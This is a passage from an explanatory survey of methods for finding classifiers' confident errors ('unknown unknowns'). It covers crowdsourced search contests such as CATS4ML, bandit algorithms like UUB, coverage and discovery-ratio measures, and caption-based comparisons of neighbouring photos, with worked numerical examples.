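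A worker then sees a real review that fits the rule. If the review is actually negative, it is an unknown unknown, and the worker reports it. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "The best part was walking out early." A worker who can't think of a suitable change rejects the task. Because the rule is only an approximation, the rewritten review counts as a discovery only if the classifier labels it positive with high confidence.

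A bandit algorithm, which balances options that have worked well against options it has hardly tried, chooses the rule for the next worker.

Vandenhof and Law tested the method on three datasets, none of which contains images:

- about 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes
- about 500,000 reviews of food sold on Amazon
- about 5,000 text messages, some of them spam

The classifier was simple and used only which words occurred in a text. The researchers removed one group of similar texts from its training data to make sure it made enough confident errors to find, so the errors were partly induced.

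*Contradict the Machine* compared its method with the algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which picks existing texts for people to label. Each method earned one point per unknown unknown and lost a fixed number of points for every action a worker took. The paper's method scored 67.5% higher on the film reviews, 32.1% higher on the food reviews and 68.5% higher on the text messages. These percentages compare scores after deductions, so they don't show how many more errors workers found, and a different deduction per action would change them.

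Vandenhof and Law also tested the method with parts removed. Without the rules, workers did far worse on the food reviews and text messages. On the film reviews the rules made little difference, probably because they described the classifier poorly there, with a precision of only 60.7%. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as using the bandit algorithm. The benefit therefore seems to have come from telling people how the classifier decides, and hardly at all from how the rules were chosen.

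In a similar task with images, the rule might be "wings and sky, therefore bird", and a worker would think of an airplane almost at once. A worker can rewrite a review in a minute but can't turn a photo of a bird into one of an airplane, so they would have to find an airplane photo.

### Ten people and 1.3 million photos

From January to April 2021, Google's CATS4ML challenge (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) asked people to search a large photo collection. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) wrote in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* that they wanted unmanipulated photos that people can interpret reliably but that many models confidently get wrong. This ruled out the computed patterns that Zhou and Firestone had shown to people, because developers learn little from such images about failures in everyday use.

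The photos came from Open Images, a public collection of about nine million pictures. Software had assigned most of the labels, and people had checked only a small portion. According to the organisers' slides, *CATS4ML* (2021), participants downloaded a list of 24 target labels and 1.3 million photos, or browsed the collection online by label. Someone who searched for "muffin" might notice a picture without a muffin in it and add it to a submission file. The results cover 23 labels, including objects such as "canoe", occupations such as "nurse" and events such as "funeral".

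Each submission was a photo and a label, and it scored if human raters disagreed with the models about whether the label applied. One photo could therefore score twice. A photo of a bagel that the models took for a doughnut was a false alarm for "doughnut" and a miss for "bagel". Much like the workers in the first version of *Beat the Machine*, participants had to wait to learn their scores, which appeared when the leaderboard updated. According to Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021), the winner would get only the title, with no prize money.

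*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten people submitted more than 14,000 pairs of photo and label, of which 13,683 met the rules. Removing duplicates left 10,668, so more than a fifth of the valid submissions repeated a pair the organisers already had.

Professional raters in the United States, India and Canada then checked every pair, with 19 people judging each one. They could say that the label applied, that it did not, or that they could not tell. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports an average of 5.6 seconds per judgement. For 8,326 pairs on which the raters disagreed with each other or with at least one model, 14 new raters saw the machine's answer and said whether it was correct.

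The researchers combined the two rounds and called a pair clear if at least 66% of the judgements agreed on yes or no:

| Raters' verdict | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The label applies | 4,300 | 40.3% |
| The label does not apply | 2,264 | 21.2% |
| No clear verdict | 4,104 | 38.5% |

More than a third of the submissions thus failed the challenge's condition that people be able to interpret the photos reliably. Some labels depended on facts that the photo did not contain, such as whether a festive meal was a Thanksgiving dinner or whether people in white coats were physicians. But even for the label "bird", raters reached no clear verdict on 1,433 of 2,781 pairs. Participants had submitted team mascots, whole roast chickens and paintings of birds. For one drawing, two thirds of the American raters said it was a bird, most of the Canadian raters said it was not, and all the Indian raters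 were unsure.

The wording of the question also affected the ratings. Among the pairs that both groups of raters saw, 35.8% changed category when the question was instead whether the machine was right. Nearly all of these moved into or out of the unclear category, and only 15 went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse.

Parrish and colleagues then compared six models' answers with the raters' on the 6,564 clear pairs. At least one model was wrong on 72.8% of them, and all six were wrong on 710 pairs, or 10.8%. Those 710 pairs make up 6.7% of everything participants submitted, excluding duplicates.

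The six models were versions of the same Google classifier, dating from 2015 to 2022, and a current model would presumably get many of these photos right. A better model would not reduce the number of unclear photos, though, because that depends on the photos and the raters. A smaller share of the finds would therefore be useful, and more of the organisers' checking would go to photos that people disagree about.

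The participants' skill is also hard to judge, because Parrish and colleagues give no figures for a random sample, like the stratified sample in *Beat the Machine*, of photos with the same labels. Some labels may have been wrong so often that any careful person would have found plenty of mistakes.

### Lookalikes, odd pictures and backgrounds

The raters also chose reasons for the models' mistakes from a list that two researchers had written after looking at about 2,000 pairs. A pair could have several reasons, and a reason counted if at least a quarter of the raters picked it.

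Among the 4,671 pairs in this analysis that fooled at least one model, the most common reason was an unexpected or atypical depiction (38%), followed by a misleading background (28%) and something that looked similar to the labelled object (23%), such as a bat that a model takes for a bird. Among the 710 pairs that fooled all six models, lookalikes were the most common reason (55%), followed by atypical depictions (33%) and misleading backgrounds (30%). Lookalikes were therefore especially likely to fool every model, whereas many atypical depictions fooled only one or two.

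This is partly to be expected from how people searched. Visual resemblances are easy to notice while browsing, and earlier experiments with adversarial images suggest that people guess a classifier's answers mainly from such visible features. A mistake that depends on subtle lighting or on the camera would be much harder to spot. The reasons are also the raters' interpretations, and nobody removed the background from a photo to check whether the model then got it right.

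The type of mistake also varied a lot by label. Of the 810 clear pairs for "chopsticks", 702 showed no chopsticks, so an error was usually a false alarm. Of the 1,348 clear pairs for "bird", 1,305 showed a bird, so an error was usually a miss. CATS4ML let participants mix the two types as they liked, and a developer who wanted to know about missed chopsticks would have learned little. Separate tasks for the two types, as in the third version of *Beat the Machine*, might have helped.

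Photos that fool models can be hard for people even when the label is not in dispute. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes a test with real photos that classifiers tend to get wrong. The researchers first trained people on 600 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes and made sure they labelled at least 90% of ordinary photos correctly. On the difficult photos, two of them got 79.5% and 76.7% right. That was much better than the classifiers did, but a single trained checker would still have been wrong about more than one photo in five. Asking 19 people, as CATS4ML did, is expensive, but it can show whether a picture is hard or one rater made a mistake.

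### If people can't make photos, they can write about them

Some later projects give people an image instead of having them search for one, and ask them to write something about it that a model will get wrong.

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), crowd workers saw a photo and typed questions, which a leading model of the time answered immediately. Workers could stop once they had fooled the model or tried ten questions, and they could skip a photo after three failed attempts. A magnifier let them ask about small details. The immediate answers gave workers the fast feedback that CATS4ML lacked. Writing questions also changes what people look for, since the photo may be ordinary and the difficulty may lie in the question.

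*WinoGAViL* (2022) turned the idea into a game about associations. A player sees a set of pictures and gives a one-word cue that fits some of them. Three other people and CLIP, an early vision-language model, then try to pick those pictures. If CLIP scores 20%, the player earns 80% for fooling it. The player also earns a second score, the average result of the three people, which is meant to stop players from writing unnatural cues that only confuse the model.

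CATS4ML might have benefited from a similar check. Its rules gave no points for a photo unless the raters disagreed with the models, but participants got their scores late and lost nothing by submitting a doubtful picture. Participants might have submitted fewer doubtful pictures, such as the roast chickens, if three people had quickly checked each photo and the score had been visible.

But neither project finds new photographs. For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, the failure has to come from the image, so people need a source of images. The workers in *Beat the Machine* uncovered many confident mistakes just by finding existing web pages, and large photo collections offer the same opportunity. A photo found in one at least proves that pictures like it exist. An image generator can now produce almost any picture a person describes, but a classifier may fail on it because of some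 quirk of the generator, so a developer would still want to check real photos.

The images in a collection and the tools for searching it limit which mistakes people can find. If Open Images contained no bagels on a dark table, nobody searching it could discover that a model fails on them. A search for the label "muffin" returns pictures that were wrongly given that label, but it misses muffins that never received it. To find those, a participant has to guess what other labels the software might have given them and search for those.

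### Do rewards favour oddities?

A bonus for each mistake gives people no reason to care how common the mistake is. A worker in *Beat the Machine* earned the same 50 cents for a page unlike any other on the web as for one of a million similar pages. Someone could pay for hundreds of errors and still miss the failure that affects most users.

Attenberg and colleagues partly answered this by training a new classifier to separate offensive from harmless pages using only the errors that workers had found. It did well, and better than a classifier trained on pages from the stratified sample. Unrelated errors would have given it little to learn from, so the workers had evidently found coherent types of page that the original classifier got wrong. Each of the two new classifiers did badly on the other's pages, which suggests that these types were largely different from the near misses in the sample.

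Coherent groups of errors help a developer because one fix may correct many errors at once. But such errors can still be rare, and some of the coherence may come from the workers' habits. Ipeirotis said in his talk that once people found a weakness in a classifier, they kept probing it, and gave pornography in several languages as an example. A hundred such submissions would look very coherent whether or not those pages were common on the web.

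He proposed to pay less for a confident error of a type that was already known, so that workers would move on to other types. He also planned to use each new error as a search query, estimate how many similar pages the web contained, and pay more for the common types, which would direct workers towards failures that matter to many people. Both were plans in 2011, and his talk gave no results for them. He did report that adding the errors to the original classifier's training data had made it worse overall. This is a danger with examples that people chose for being difficult, since training on too many of them distorts what a model learns as normal.

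The same problem affects the numbers from CATS4ML. Participants submitted 2,781 pairs for "bird" and only 45 for "nurse", but these counts don't measure relative difficulty. Parrish and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap: the collection had more bird photos, they were easier to browse, and people knew more ways a bird can appear. Likewise, the 10.8% figure is not the share of Open Images photos that all six models got wrong.

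How much this matters depends on why someone is searching. A single hate page may badly embarrass an advertiser, so even a very rare type of miss is worth paying 50 cents to find. A developer who has money to collect 10,000 more training photos needs to know which failures are common. To learn that, the developer has to follow up each discovery by counting similar images in a sample that wasn't chosen for difficulty.

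## How can an algorithm choose which images people should check?

Instead of browsing a photo collection for mistakes, a person can check images that an algorithm chooses. The person then only has to answer a simple question about each image, such as "Is this a cat?" The number of questions is limited, so the algorithm needs to choose many images that the classifier gets wrong. The two obvious ways of choosing images do badly at finding unknown unknowns.

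Random sampling finds errors slowly because most confident predictions are right. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of them, people have to check 50 images on average to find one error. A random sample is better suited to estimating the overall error rate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased but typically varies a lot from sample to sample.

Uncertainty sampling usually finds more errors per check, but they are mostly known unknowns, and the airplane labelled "bird" would come close to last.

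### Sort the images into groups, then follow the errors

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores, not its training data. The developer first names a critical class, one for which false alarms have serious consequences. The algorithm then keeps only the images that the classifier assigned to this class with confidence above a threshold (0.65 in the experiments).

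Next, the algorithm sorts these images into groups. Images in a group should look alike, have similar confidence scores, and differ from images in other groups. Each group also gets a short description made of simple conditions, such as containing one kind of patch and lacking another. The algorithm repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining images relative to its penalty, until every image has a group. The penalty is higher for mixed groups and long descriptions.

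An algorithm can do better than chance at choosing images with errors only if two assumptions hold. The errors must be concentrated in certain kinds of images, as they tend to be when the training data lacked those kinds, and the available image features must distinguish those kinds.

A bandit algorithm then decides which group the next image comes from. Each check earns a utility:

utility = (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right) − γ × cost of the check

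For images, the researchers set the cost to 1 and γ to 0.2, so finding an error earns 0.8 and checking a correct prediction loses 0.2. The algorithm begins with one check in every group. After that, it calculates a priority for each group and draws a random unchecked image from the group with the highest priority:

priority = average utility in the group so far + √(2 × ln N / n)

Here n is the number of checks in the group and N is the total across all groups. The first term favours groups where people have found errors. The square root is a bonus for groups with few checks, whose true error rate could still be much higher than the rate found so far.

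Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version of this rule UUB, short for Bandit for Unknown Unknowns. Unlike in a standard bandit, a group can run out of errors, so UUB gives older results less weight as the group shrinks. If a group had 100 images left just after a check and has 50 left now, that check counts half as much in the average and in n and N.

### An illustration with three groups

Suppose a classifier has confidently labelled 1,000 images "cat", and people can check 100 of them. The numbers are invented:

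- Group A has 600 images, of which 2% are errors.
- Group B has 250 images, of which 8% are errors.
- Group C has 150 images, of which 40% are errors.

The algorithm isn't given these rates. The table compares the results of choosing at random, using UUB's rule (approximate), and choosing perfectly with knowledge of the rates.

| Method | Checks in A, B and C | Expected errors found | Total utility |
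|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60, 25, 15 | 9 | −11 |
| UUB (approximate) | 14, 17, 69 | 29 | 9 |
| Always group C | 0, 0, 100 | 40 | 20 |

UUB finds about three times as many errors as random choice. It still uses almost a third of its checks on groups A and B, because the bonus makes it keep testing whether they contain few errors. Uncertainty sampling would do worse than random choice here if the classifier were most confident about group C, because it would use all 100 checks on the other two groups and find between 2 and 8 errors.

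The advantage depends on how the errors are distributed. If all three groups had the average error rate of 9.2%, every method in the table would find about 9 errors.

A bandit can also use the classifier's own classes as groups. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) does this to find the class on which a classifier is least accurate. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a random accuracy for each class from the range that is plausible given the checks so far, and generally picks the next image from the class with the lowest draw. Classes with few checks have a wide range, so the method still picks them sometimes, without needing an explicit bonus.

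### Cats and dogs of the wrong colour

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method on three text datasets and on 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. From the half of the photos used for training, they kept only black dogs and cats that were not black. A classifier trained on these photos can separate cats from dogs by colour alone, and will then confidently label a white dog "cat". The method searched for errors among the confident "cat" predictions, and could have 20% of them checked.

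The groups concentrated the errors. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is lower when a few groups hold most of the errors. Across the four datasets, entropy was 32% to 37% lower than when they shuffled the images randomly among groups of the same sizes.

They compared the complete method with four simpler ones:

- random choice
- uncertainty sampling, starting just above the 0.65 threshold
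- choosing the images that were least similar to the training images on average
- choosing the images whose closest training image was furthest away

The paper compared the methods by cumulative regret, which is the utility a method misses by not always choosing the best group. UUB had the lowest regret, even though, unlike the two similarity methods, it could not use the training data. The paper shows regret only as curves, which make the ranking clear but not the size of UUB's advantage.

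Three of the groups contained mainly white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs, respectively. UUB soon began choosing the white cats less often, as the classifier labelled most of them correctly. It chose the chihuahuas often until none were left, and it kept choosing the brown dogs.

The experiment favoured the method because the researchers induced the kind of error it assumes, by leaving a large, visually distinct group of images out of the training data. The main results also come from a decision tree that used only the presence or absence of small image patches, a weak image classifier even in 2017. The experiment shows that the search works when its assumptions hold, but it did not test how often they hold for current models.

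### Five photos of much the same cat

This utility function gives the fifth photo of a white chihuahua the same value as the first photo of a brown dog. Bansal and Weld objected that a developer learns much less from the fifth chihuahua photo. They also objected that an error on an image unlike any other counts as much as an error on one in the middle of a large group of similar images, where the classifier may be wrong many times.

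A bandit algorithm makes the problem worse because it keeps returning to areas where it has already found errors. Bansal and Weld rebuilt the cats-and-dogs test with "dog" as the critical class and no black cats in the training data. Most of the first five errors that an ideal bandit would find were tabby cats near a cage. A developer who saw only these might fix the cage problem and never learn about the errors on black cats.

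They proposed to reward errors for how much of the collection they help to explain:

coverage utility = sum over all images of (confidence × similarity to the nearest error found)

The sum includes every image in the search, whether or not anyone has checked it. Similarity is close to 1 for a near-copy and falls towards 0 with distance. Suppose an unchecked image has a similarity of 0.90 to the closest known error. Finding another error in the same group might raise this to 0.92, which adds almost nothing to the sum. Finding an error in an unexplored group could raise the similarity of many images from near 0 to 0.90.

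For each image, the algorithm multiplies the estimated probability that the classifier's prediction is wrong by the coverage that this error would add. It then asks people to check the image with the highest product. The probability starts from the classifier's confidence and changes as people check other images in the same group. For example, if the starting estimate is 10% and counts as much as five checks, finding 4 errors in 10 checks would raise the estimate to (0.5 + 4)/(5 + 10), or 30%.

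Averaged over the search, this algorithm achieved 46% more coverage utility than UUB on the cat and dog photos and 24% to 43% more on the three text datasets. Bansal and Weld also compared it with a greedy search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance. Their algorithm reached 48% of that search's utility on the photos and 59% to 74% on the texts.

UUB was designed for a different measure, so beating it on coverage is not surprising, and even uncertainty sampling did so. The coverage measure is also flawed for photos because it compared raw pixels (in a compressed form), so two pictures of the same cat in different positions could count as very different. Embeddings from a modern network would probably better match what people mean by similar.

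### Errors that the confidence score already predicts

Maurer and Bennette pointed out in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) that a confidence threshold of 0.65 lets in many unsurprising errors, since even a well-calibrated classifier is wrong on 35% of its predictions at that confidence. A search can find many "unknown unknowns" just by choosing images with confidence close to the threshold.

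Maurer and Bennette found that the coverage measure has the same problem. It rewards finding errors that lie near confident predictions, even when the model's confidence in the errors themselves is low. They used the datasets that Bansal and Weld had released to run uncertainty sampling and the coverage algorithm on 1,000 random samples, with 100 checks each. Uncertainty sampling achieved more coverage utility on all four datasets, whereas Bansal and Weld had reported that the coverage algorithm did better on all four. The repeated sampling makes it unlikely that Maurer and Bennette's result was luck, so the coverage algorithm's advantage over this simple baseline is doubtful.

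Their alternative measure asks whether a search finds more errors than the confidence scores predict:

discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the checked images

If people check 50 images that the classifier labeled with a confidence of 0.90, they should expect 5 errors. If they find 5, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 1, and they have learned nothing they couldn't have predicted from the scores. If they find 15, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the classifier is badly overconfident about these images.

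Maurer and Bennette designed a search that gives larger rewards for more confident errors and favours errors spread across the collection. On the cat and dog images, its median discovery ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage algorithm and 1.6 times that of UUB and uncertainty sampling.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, repeated the comparison with images only. They used three classifiers, each with a different cause of error:

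- a cat-and-dog classifier that had seen no black cats in training
- a classifier of faces by gender, trained on colour photos and tested on grey ones
- a shoe classifier that they had deliberately trained for too long

The researchers first used separate images to better calibrate the classifiers' confidence scores. They then ran each search with 50 checks and repeated this 1,000 times on random sets of 2,000 confident predictions.

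UUB, the coverage algorithm, uncertainty sampling and random choice all had discovery ratios of about 1 on the cat-and-dog and shoe images, meaning that they found errors at roughly the rate the confidence scores predicted. All four had ratios of almost 2 on the grey faces, but nearly any search would have done as well there, because the classifier was overconfident about the grey photos in general.

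In Bennette and colleagues' own search, an algorithm looks for the smallest change to each image's pixels that makes the classifier switch its label. Confident predictions usually take a larger change. If a small change is enough to switch a confident prediction, the confidence may be too high, so people check the images whose labels switch most easily for their level of confidence. On the cat and dog images, this search found four times as many errors as predicted after 20 checks and more than twice as many after 50. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur or on a light background, which gave the researchers a hypothesis about what the classifier had learned.

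Uncertainty sampling and the coverage algorithm, however, found the most errors overall. In the original experiment, UUB beat uncertainty sampling, and the results may differ partly because the classifiers were different. A developer who wants to find as many errors as possible can start with the images the classifier is least confident about. The more elaborate searches are worthwhile only for finding errors that the confidence scores don't predict, and on that measure UUB and the coverage algorithm did no better than random choice on two of the three image sets.

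### Using a second network to pick the images

All of these searches keep the same picture of which images are alike, however many answers people give. Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, instead used a second network that learns from the answers:

1. A network already trained on ImageNet turns each image into an embedding, and an algorithm sorts the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes.
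2. Wherever an image's cluster disagrees with the classifier's label, the image becomes a candidate for checking.
3. People label the candidates, starting with those whose cluster is least certain.
4. The second network trains on these labels and predicts the class of the remaining images. New disagreements with the classifier become the next candidates, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

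The test again used images of cats and dogs, with no black cats in the training data. When the simulated people were always right, the method found more errors than UUB, the coverage algorithm, and four simpler baselines. The coverage algorithm did about as well as uncertainty sampling, and both beat UUB.

The researchers then made the simulated people give wrong answers at fixed rates from 5% to 30%. At 30%, the method still found about 320 errors, while the coverage algorithm found fewer than 200. Asking three unreliable people about each image instead of one lowered the number of errors found, because the same budget covered only a third as many images. With fewer than 100 queries, the method did worse than with one person, since the second network had too few correct examples to learn from.

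Much of the advantage may come from the second network's earlier training. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so a network trained on it can separate cats from dogs accurately before anyone answers a question. If a developer has such a network, replacing the original classifier might be simpler than searching for its errors. The method is more useful when the classifier belongs to someone else, or when the second network is no better overall but makes different mistakes.

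### Is low confidence still the method to beat?

Software engineers work on a closely related problem called test input prioritization. They rank a whole set of unlabelled images so that people who check them in order find errors as early as possible. Every error counts, whether or not the classifier was confident.

Low confidence is still a strong signal for choosing which images people should check. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that simple confidence scores have repeatedly been hard to beat in large comparisons on well-trained classifiers. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 22 earlier ranking methods and found that the recent ones had no consistent advantage over simple uncertainty scores, even though the recent methods usually need more information and computing power.

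Their own method adds a second signal. An image is ambiguous if it lies between two classes and atypical if it lies far from the training images of its predicted class. The airplane might well be atypical, because it would lie some distance from the real birds, but it would not be ambiguous. The method calculates both from embeddings and ranks the images by a weighted sum.

When Li and colleagues ranked photos from 100 ImageNet classes by confidence, the average error came 13.1% of the way down the list, compared with 12.6% for the new method. A random order would give 50% and a perfect one 5.6%, so there was little left to gain. The difference was much larger for pictures of house numbers, half of which had been altered to mislead the network. Ranking these by confidence was no better than a random order, while the new method placed the average error 34% of the way down.

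*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks images using copies of the network saved during training. An image ranks higher if its predicted probabilities differ a lot between copies, or if the final network's top two classes are close. On small photos in 100 classes, the first 500 images scored 0.84, compared with 0.80 when ranked by confidence and 0.19 in a random order. A perfect order would score 1. The method needs the saved copies, so it can't test a classifier that someone else provides. It could also miss errors that every copy made confidently, such as calling an airplane a bird.

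Neither paper separately reports how many confident errors its method finds. A method can therefore score well by ranking hundreds of known unknowns near the top, even if it leaves the airplanes near the bottom.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a person instead confirms whether an error belongs to the same group as earlier ones, and an algorithm learns to recognise the group. The test used online comments, not images. For comments with the reaction "disagree", the algorithm recognised membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 of about 12,500 available answers. Uncertainty sampling worked best here because borderline cases are the most informative for learning where the group ends.

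### The people in these tests were mostly simulated

In the image experiments above, a simulated oracle stands in for the person who checks images. It answers immediately, doesn't tire and, except in Dong and colleagues' noise tests, makes no mistakes. This is a fair approximation for photos of cats and dogs, since most people would label nearly all of them correctly, but it is much less realistic for bird species or X-rays.

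Wrong answers from people waste some checks and make the algorithm worse at choosing which images to check next. Suppose people gave the wrong answer for 30% of the images in the three-group illustration. The error rates would appear to be 31%, 33% and 46% instead of 2%, 8% and 40%. A bandit would need many more checks to identify group C as the one with the highest error rate. In group A, people would report about 31 errors per 100 checks, of which only one or two would be real.

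Dong and colleagues gave every image the same chance of a wrong answer and left differences in difficulty to future work. In practice, people make more mistakes on some images than on others. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) argues that people are also more likely to mislabel the cases a classifier is unsure about, which are the cases uncertainty sampling sends them. A search for atypical images could have a similar problem if those images are also hard for people.

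Asking more people helps only partly. If three people are each wrong 30% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 22% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, and 30% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Some images, including many of the CATS4ML submissions, have no right answer, but a simulated oracle would still give each one a definite label.

Fatigue could also make a bandit algorithm leave a group too early. If a tired worker starts approving every prediction, the group will appear to have no errors left even when it still has many. Another practical difficulty is that UUB and the coverage algorithm need each answer before they choose the next image, while crowd workers label many images at the same time. A real project would have to choose images in batches, so the algorithm would learn from the answers less often than it did in these tests.

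## What is gained when people describe images and a machine extends the description?

In the searches described in the previous section, a person answers with a single label. The algorithm learns from this label that a photo shows a dog, but not that the dog is white or lying on a pale carpet. A person can see these details at a glance and describe them in a sentence. Three workflows published between 2020 and 2022 collect such descriptions, which an algorithm then uses to find more errors.

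A description is useful because it can apply to many photos. For example, "the model labels airplanes as birds" covers every airplane in the collection, including those nobody has looked at.

### Train a second classifier on the pattern

In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) extended the *Beat the Machine* game into Patterned Beat the Machine. As Han and colleagues describe it, people look for a pattern among unknown unknowns, and a second classifier trained on that pattern finds more of them. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) call this second model an expansion classifier. It learns from crowd workers' labels for the first errors, then searches an unlabelled collection.

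Suppose people notice that several photos wrongly labelled "bird" show airplanes. The researchers train an expansion classifier to recognise airplanes and run it on 2,000 photos that the original model confidently labelled "bird". In this invented example, 80 of the 2,000 are airplanes. The expansion classifier recognises 95% of them but also flags 5% of the other photos, so it returns 76 airplanes and 96 false alarms. Someone who checks all 172 will find 76 real errors (44%), compared with about seven in 172 photos drawn at random from the 2,000.

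Cabrera and colleagues, who developed a way to collect users' own reports of a model's failures, point out that the method has two requirements. Somebody has to find the first unknown unknowns, for instance through a game like *Beat the Machine*. Every concept also needs a classifier that can recognise it, which Liu and colleagues themselves say is often difficult. Airplanes are easy to recognise, but "a person reaching for a cup" is harder because it involves an action and a relation between two things. The method does, however, need less manual analysis than reading through hundreds of reports.

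The second requirement matters less today, because a vision-language model can rank photos by how well they match a phrase without any training on that phrase. But a search for airplanes returns photos of airplanes, so if the classifier also labels clocks as trains, someone has to discover that separately.

### Compare the neighbours

Han and colleagues wanted to find errors without anyone having to name a pattern first. They also objected to searches that concentrate on a few promising groups, because these miss errors scattered elsewhere. Their method checks which other photos are close to each confident prediction. A photo of an airplane is close to other airplanes if closeness is based on people's descriptions, but it may be close to gulls if closeness is based on the features a network computes from the pixels.

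The test used COCO, a public collection in which five crowd workers wrote a caption for each photo. Han and colleagues kept photos with a single type of object from six classes: airplanes, birds, clocks, giraffes, trains and zebras. The training set contained about 330 photos each of birds, trains and zebras, and none of the other three classes. The test set contained about 1,000 photos from all six classes in roughly equal numbers. Each round, or iteration, went like this:

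1. The researchers trained the classifier and recorded its predictions on the test photos.
2. A program collected the nouns from each photo's five captions, merged synonyms such as "airplane" and "aeroplane", and counted them.
3. For each photo with a confidence of at least 0.65, the program listed the 100 most similar photos twice, once using the nouns and once using the network's features.
4. The 100 photos whose two lists differed most became the suspects.
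5. The suspects joined the training data, each with the noun that its captions mentioned most often as its label. The researchers then drew a new test set and started again.

Some workers write "pigeon" where others write "bird", so counting nouns runs into the same problem that came up with Rosch's basic level. The program therefore gives the more general word partial credit for each more specific one. If "bird" is eight steps below the top of a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts and "pigeon" is ten, each "pigeon" adds 8/10 of a mention to the count for "bird".

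The counts then become a list of weights, one for each noun:

weight = (mentions of the noun / mentions of all nouns for this photo) × log(number of photos / number of photos with this noun)

Suppose the captions for an airplane photo mention "airplane" five times, "sky" three times and "runway" twice. Among 1,000 photos, 160 have captions with "airplane", 400 with "sky" and 50 with "runway". With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.92 for "airplane", 0.27 for "sky" and 0.60 for "runway". "Sky" gets a low weight because it appears in the captions of so many photos, including those of birds.

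To compare the two lists of similar photos, Han and colleagues used rank-biased overlap. This measure is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. It looks at the first entry of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. The agreement at depth d, written A_d, is the number of photos that both lists contain down to that depth, divided by d. The score is a weighted average of these agreements. For lists that stop after k entries, a simple form is

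overlap = (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + … + p^(k−1) × A_k) / (1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1))

Because p is less than 1, the top of the lists counts most. Suppose the captions put three other airplanes, A, B and C, closest to a photo, while the network's features put a gull, G, first and then A and B. With p = 0.9:

| Depth | By captions | By network features | Agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | G | 0 | 1 |
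| 2 | A, B | G, A | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | A, B, C | G, A, B | 2/3 | 0.81 |

The overlap is (0 + 0.45 + 0.54) / 2.71, or 0.37. If the network's list were A, B, G, with the same gull in last place, the overlap would be 0.90. Han and colleagues applied the measure to lists of 100 photos but do not state their value of p.

### From 46% to 83%

In the first iteration, the classifier got 46% of the test photos right. It could not have done much better because it had no label for airplanes, clocks or giraffes. By the fifth iteration, after four additions to the training data, accuracy had reached 83%, and it rose little afterwards.

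This result comes from a version called Pick3, which adds only photos of the three missing classes. A developer who knows that clocks are missing could collect photos of clocks without a search. Pick6, the version for a developer who doesn't know what is missing, adds the suspects regardless of what they show. It had reached only 61% by the fifth iteration and took ten to reach 82%.

The first batch of suspected errors was also less impressive than the final accuracy suggests. Of the 100 photos that Pick6 chose, 55 showed a missing class, but those classes accounted for 51% of all predictions in that iteration, so choosing photos at random might have done almost as well. Han and colleagues did not include random selection among their baselines, and the two percentages are not quite comparable because the method skips predictions with a confidence below 0.65.

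The other 45 suspects were birds, trains and zebras, and the classifier got 94% of its predictions on those classes right. Han and colleagues explain that even photos with one labelled object can be complicated. If a photo shows a bird on water, people may describe the bird while the network's features mostly reflect the water, so the neighbours differ even though the label is correct. A low overlap can therefore indicate an unusual photo as easily as a wrong label.

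After two additions, retraining had also significantly lowered the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers on the missing classes. By the second iteration with Pick3, this confidence was about as low as for wrong answers on the familiar classes, while Pick6 took until the ninth iteration to reach that level. Many remaining errors had therefore become known unknowns. Han and colleagues suggest spending a few rounds on descriptions and then switching to uncertainty sampling, which can find these errors and needs no captions.

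### What the captions cost

For the same number of selected photos, Pick6 found more unknown unknowns than either UUB or the coverage algorithm. But up to about 500 selected photos, retraining on the coverage algorithm's choices gave better results on the missing classes than retraining on Pick6's, because the coverage algorithm's choices were spread more evenly over airplanes, clocks and giraffes. Pick6 favoured airplanes, the class on which captions and features disagreed most. Retraining on Pick6's choices gave better results than both baselines only beyond about 500 photos.

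The methods also require different amounts of human work to select the same number of photos. UUB and the coverage algorithm need one answer for each photo they select. Han and colleagues' method needs captions for the whole test set before it can select anything, so choosing 100 photos takes about 5,000 captions. Each new iteration draws a new test set, and most of its photos need captions too.

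Anyone with those captions can also find most of the errors more directly. If five people write "airplane" and the classifier's label is "bird", a program can flag the photo without comparing any neighbours. The researchers use the same information to label the suspects with the most frequent noun, but they did not test this simpler check, so it is unclear what comparing neighbours adds. It might help where people's words do not match the class names, as with dog breeds, but none of the six classes here was like that.

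Crowd workers wrote the COCO captions for general use, before anyone planned this search. Because real people wrote them, the experiment is more realistic than one with a simulated oracle. But it did not measure the time or money needed for people to write captions while looking for errors.

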